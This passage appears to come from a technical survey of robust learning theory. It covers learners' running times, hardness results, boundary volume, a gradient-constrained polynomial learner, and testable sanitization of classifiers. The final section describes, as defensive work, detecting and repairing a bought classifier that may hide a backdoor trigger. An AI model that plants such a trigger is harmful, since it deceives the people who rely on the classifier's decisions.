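Robustly realisable data has no bad examples, so the algorithm doesn't have to guess and $M+1$ rounds suffice. With noise, guessing raises the running time to $n^{O(\log(1/a)/(c^2\delta^2))}$, times a polynomial in 1/ε. This is polynomial in $n$ for fixed δ, but impractical. For 784 pixels and $a=c=\delta=0.1$, taking the unspecified constant in $M$ as 1, the number of repetitions has more than 100,000 digits.

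For an $\ell_p$ norm with fixed $p$ between 2 and infinity, $M$ does not depend on $n$, so the dimension enters the running time only as a polynomial factor, alongside a term of $(1/a)^{O(p/(c^2\delta^2))}$. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that proper learners cannot avoid the worse dependence for the maximum norm, assuming the Gap Exponential Time Hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis is that even approximately solving 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem, takes exponential time. Under this assumption, for some small constant $c$ and an error factor of 1.5, no proper learner runs in time $n^{o(1/\delta^2)}$, even with an extra factor that depends on $\delta$ in any way and another that is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

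The reduction starts from a labelling game like those used to prove that Quadratic Programming is hard. If the game has $k$ vertices to label, the resulting learning problem has δ of order $1/\sqrt k$. Trying every labelling takes time $n^{O(k)}$, which is $n^{O(1/\delta^2)}$, and the hypothesis implies that no algorithm is much faster. The result leaves open whether a learner could be much faster if it guaranteed only a much smaller radius, such as δ/10.

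### Boundary volume

These results hold for every distribution of inputs. Learners that assume a well-behaved distribution can get within an additive ε of the best error, without the factor of $1+a$. They treat accuracy and robustness separately, and measure robustness by the boundary volume:

$$\mathrm{vol}_\delta(f)=\Pr_x\big[\,f(x+z)\ne f(x)\ \text{ for some } z\text{ with }\|z\|_2\le\delta\,\big].$$

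The boundary volume is the probability that a Euclidean perturbation of length at most δ can change the classifier's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The robust error is at most the classification error plus the boundary volume. For standard Gaussian inputs, a halfspace has boundary volume at most 0.8δ in any dimension.

The usual way to learn halfspaces with arbitrary label noise under such distributions is to fit a low-degree polynomial and threshold it. The resulting classifier can be as accurate as the best halfspace but fragile. Lange and Vasilyan give the example of the sign of a product of $k$ coordinates, which flips whenever one coordinate crosses zero. For Gaussian inputs and large $k$, at least one of the $k$ coordinates is within $1/k$ of zero about 55% of the time, so a perturbation of size $1/k$ is enough to change more than half of the predictions.

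To prevent this, Lange and Vasilyan limit how often random noise may change the polynomial's output, a convex constraint on its coefficients. They then split the input space into four parts, threshold the polynomial differently in each, and flip the label of every isolated point, meaning one whose label random noise nearly always changes. The resulting classifier's ordinary error is still within $O(\varepsilon)$ of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume is $O(\delta+\varepsilon)$.

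The last step relies on halfspaces having no isolated points. Suppose the true classifier is positive only between two parallel hyperplanes a distance of δ/100 apart. Noise on the scale of δ moves nearly every point in this band outside it, so the correction flips the whole band and leaves a constant classifier. The band has probability of order δ, so flipping it also makes the classifier less accurate when δ is much larger than ε.

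### A convex condition on the gradient

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, extend the approach to every class of functions with a small boundary. They compare the learner with all functions whose boundary volume is at most $Kr$ at every radius $r$, where $K\ge1$. Under a Gaussian distribution, $K$ is a constant for halfspaces and balls, of order $\sqrt{\log m}$ for intersections of $m$ halfspaces, and at most of order $n^{1/4}$ for convex sets.

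Suppose the learner fits a polynomial $P$ to labels of 0 and 1, picks a random threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, and labels $x$ by whether $P(x)\ge t$. The label changes inside the ball of radius δ around $x$ only if $t$ lies between the lowest and highest values of $P$ on the ball. A small average gap between these values would therefore give a small boundary volume. The average gap is a convex function of the coefficients, but computing the highest value of a polynomial on a ball is NP-hard in general, which is also the obstacle for the ellipsoid learner.

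Lange and colleagues get around it with an extra variable. They learn a polynomial $Q(x,a)$, use $Q(x,0)$ to make predictions, and require

$$\|\nabla_xQ(x,a)\|_2\ \le\ \frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}(x,a).$$

To see what this achieves, take any $z$ of length at most δ and move in a straight line from $(x,\delta)$ to $(x+z,0)$. Whenever $a$ falls by a small amount, $x$ moves by at most that amount. The movement of $x$ can raise $Q$ by at most $\|\nabla_xQ\|_2$ per unit, while the fall in $a$ lowers it by at least as much. So $Q$ cannot rise along the way. A similar path from $(x,-\delta)$ gives the other half of

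$$Q(x,-\delta)\ \le\ Q(x+z,0)\ \le\ Q(x,\delta).$$

The learner only needs to keep the average of $Q(x,\delta)-Q(x,-\delta)$ small, which is a linear constraint. The gradient condition is also convex, because it bounds the norm of one linear function of the coefficients by another linear function. For a linear predictor $\langle w,x\rangle$, we can take $Q(x,a)=\langle w,x\rangle+a\|w\|_2$, which makes the upper bound the dual-norm formula for the worst perturbation. For other polynomials, the bounds may be loose. According to the paper's note on its use of AI, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol proposed the extra variable.

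The training data contain no information about how far a point is from the boundary, so it is not obvious that an accurate $Q$ exists. The proof constructs one from the target function $f$. Let $B(x,a)$ be 1 if $x$ lies in the positive region of $f$ after that region is expanded by $a$ (or shrunk, if $a$ is negative). Then $B(x,\delta)$ and $B(x,-\delta)$ differ only within about $\delta$ of the boundary, so their average difference is at most $K\delta$. Smoothing $B$ with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ makes it differentiable and close to a polynomial. Keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ requires $\sigma$ to be at most about $\varepsilon/K$.

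This polynomial satisfies the gradient condition only approximately, so the program allows a tiny average violation. The smoothing then ensures that the bounds hold, with a small correction, around all but a small fraction of inputs. The violation must be exponentially small in $\delta^2/\sigma^2$, which requires a polynomial of degree about $1/\sigma^2+\delta^2/\sigma^4$. With σ = ε/K, the running time is

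$$n^{\tilde O(K^2/\varepsilon^2+K^4\delta^2/\varepsilon^4)}.$$

When $K\delta$ is at most of order ε, the exponent matches, up to logarithmic factors, a known lower bound for a broad family of algorithms. That lower bound holds even when the output need not be robust. Still, with $K=1$, ε = 0.1 and $n=784$ inputs, $n^{K^2/\varepsilon^2}$ is about $10^{289}$.

The final classifier applies a different threshold in each of three parts of the input space. Its classification error is at most ε above that of the best function in the class, and its boundary volume at radius δ is $O(K\delta)$. Unlike the approximation factor γ, the constant hidden in $O(K\delta)$ multiplies the probability of a fragile input, not the radius. With ε = $K\delta$, the robust error is at most the error of the best function plus $O(K\delta)$, and the running time is $n^{\tilde O(1/\delta^2)}$.

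The Gaussian assumption affects the scale of δ. In 784 dimensions a typical input has length 28, and a halfspace may have a boundary volume of 0.1 at δ = 0.125. An adversary can move an input that Euclidean distance by changing every coordinate by only 0.0045. Lange and colleagues extend the theorem to the wider family of strongly log-concave distributions, but that proof depends on an approximation result that other researchers have announced and not yet published.

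### Repairing a classifier under any distribution

Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry*, make no assumption about the distribution. In their motivating example, a bank buys a loan-approval classifier from another company and wants to know whether it is safe. The classifier could contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that lets an applicant change the decision by slightly altering the application. Testing whether the boundary is small is hard, so they ask for an algorithm that is also allowed to repair the classifier.

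In the model Lange and colleagues describe, the algorithm can query the classifier at any point and draw samples from the distribution. It must either reject the classifier or return a similar one with a small boundary volume, and it may not reject a classifier that meets the promised conditions. The guarantee for the repaired classifier holds at a radius smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, which is 28 for an image of 784 pixels. Zampetakis and colleagues show that this loss is unavoidable, up to logarithmic factors, for arbitrary distributions. In their general guarantee, the permitted disagreement with the original classifier depends on the bound on boundary volume, and closer agreement requires further assumptions.

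Lange and colleagues' learner can similarly replace a suspect classifier at the full radius if the inputs are Gaussian. The user labels fresh random inputs with the suspect classifier and trains the replacement on them. The replacement has a small boundary volume whether or not the original did, and its predictions are similar to the original's if the original is close to some function with a small boundary volume.

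No learner could do this from labelled examples under every distribution. For example, the codewords of an error-correcting code are an exponentially large set of points that are all far apart, so a classifier can label them in any way and still be constant in a ball around each one. A learner that sees the labels of some codewords therefore learns nothing about the labels of the others, and would need exponentially many examples. The repair algorithm avoids this problem because it can query the original classifier at any codeword.
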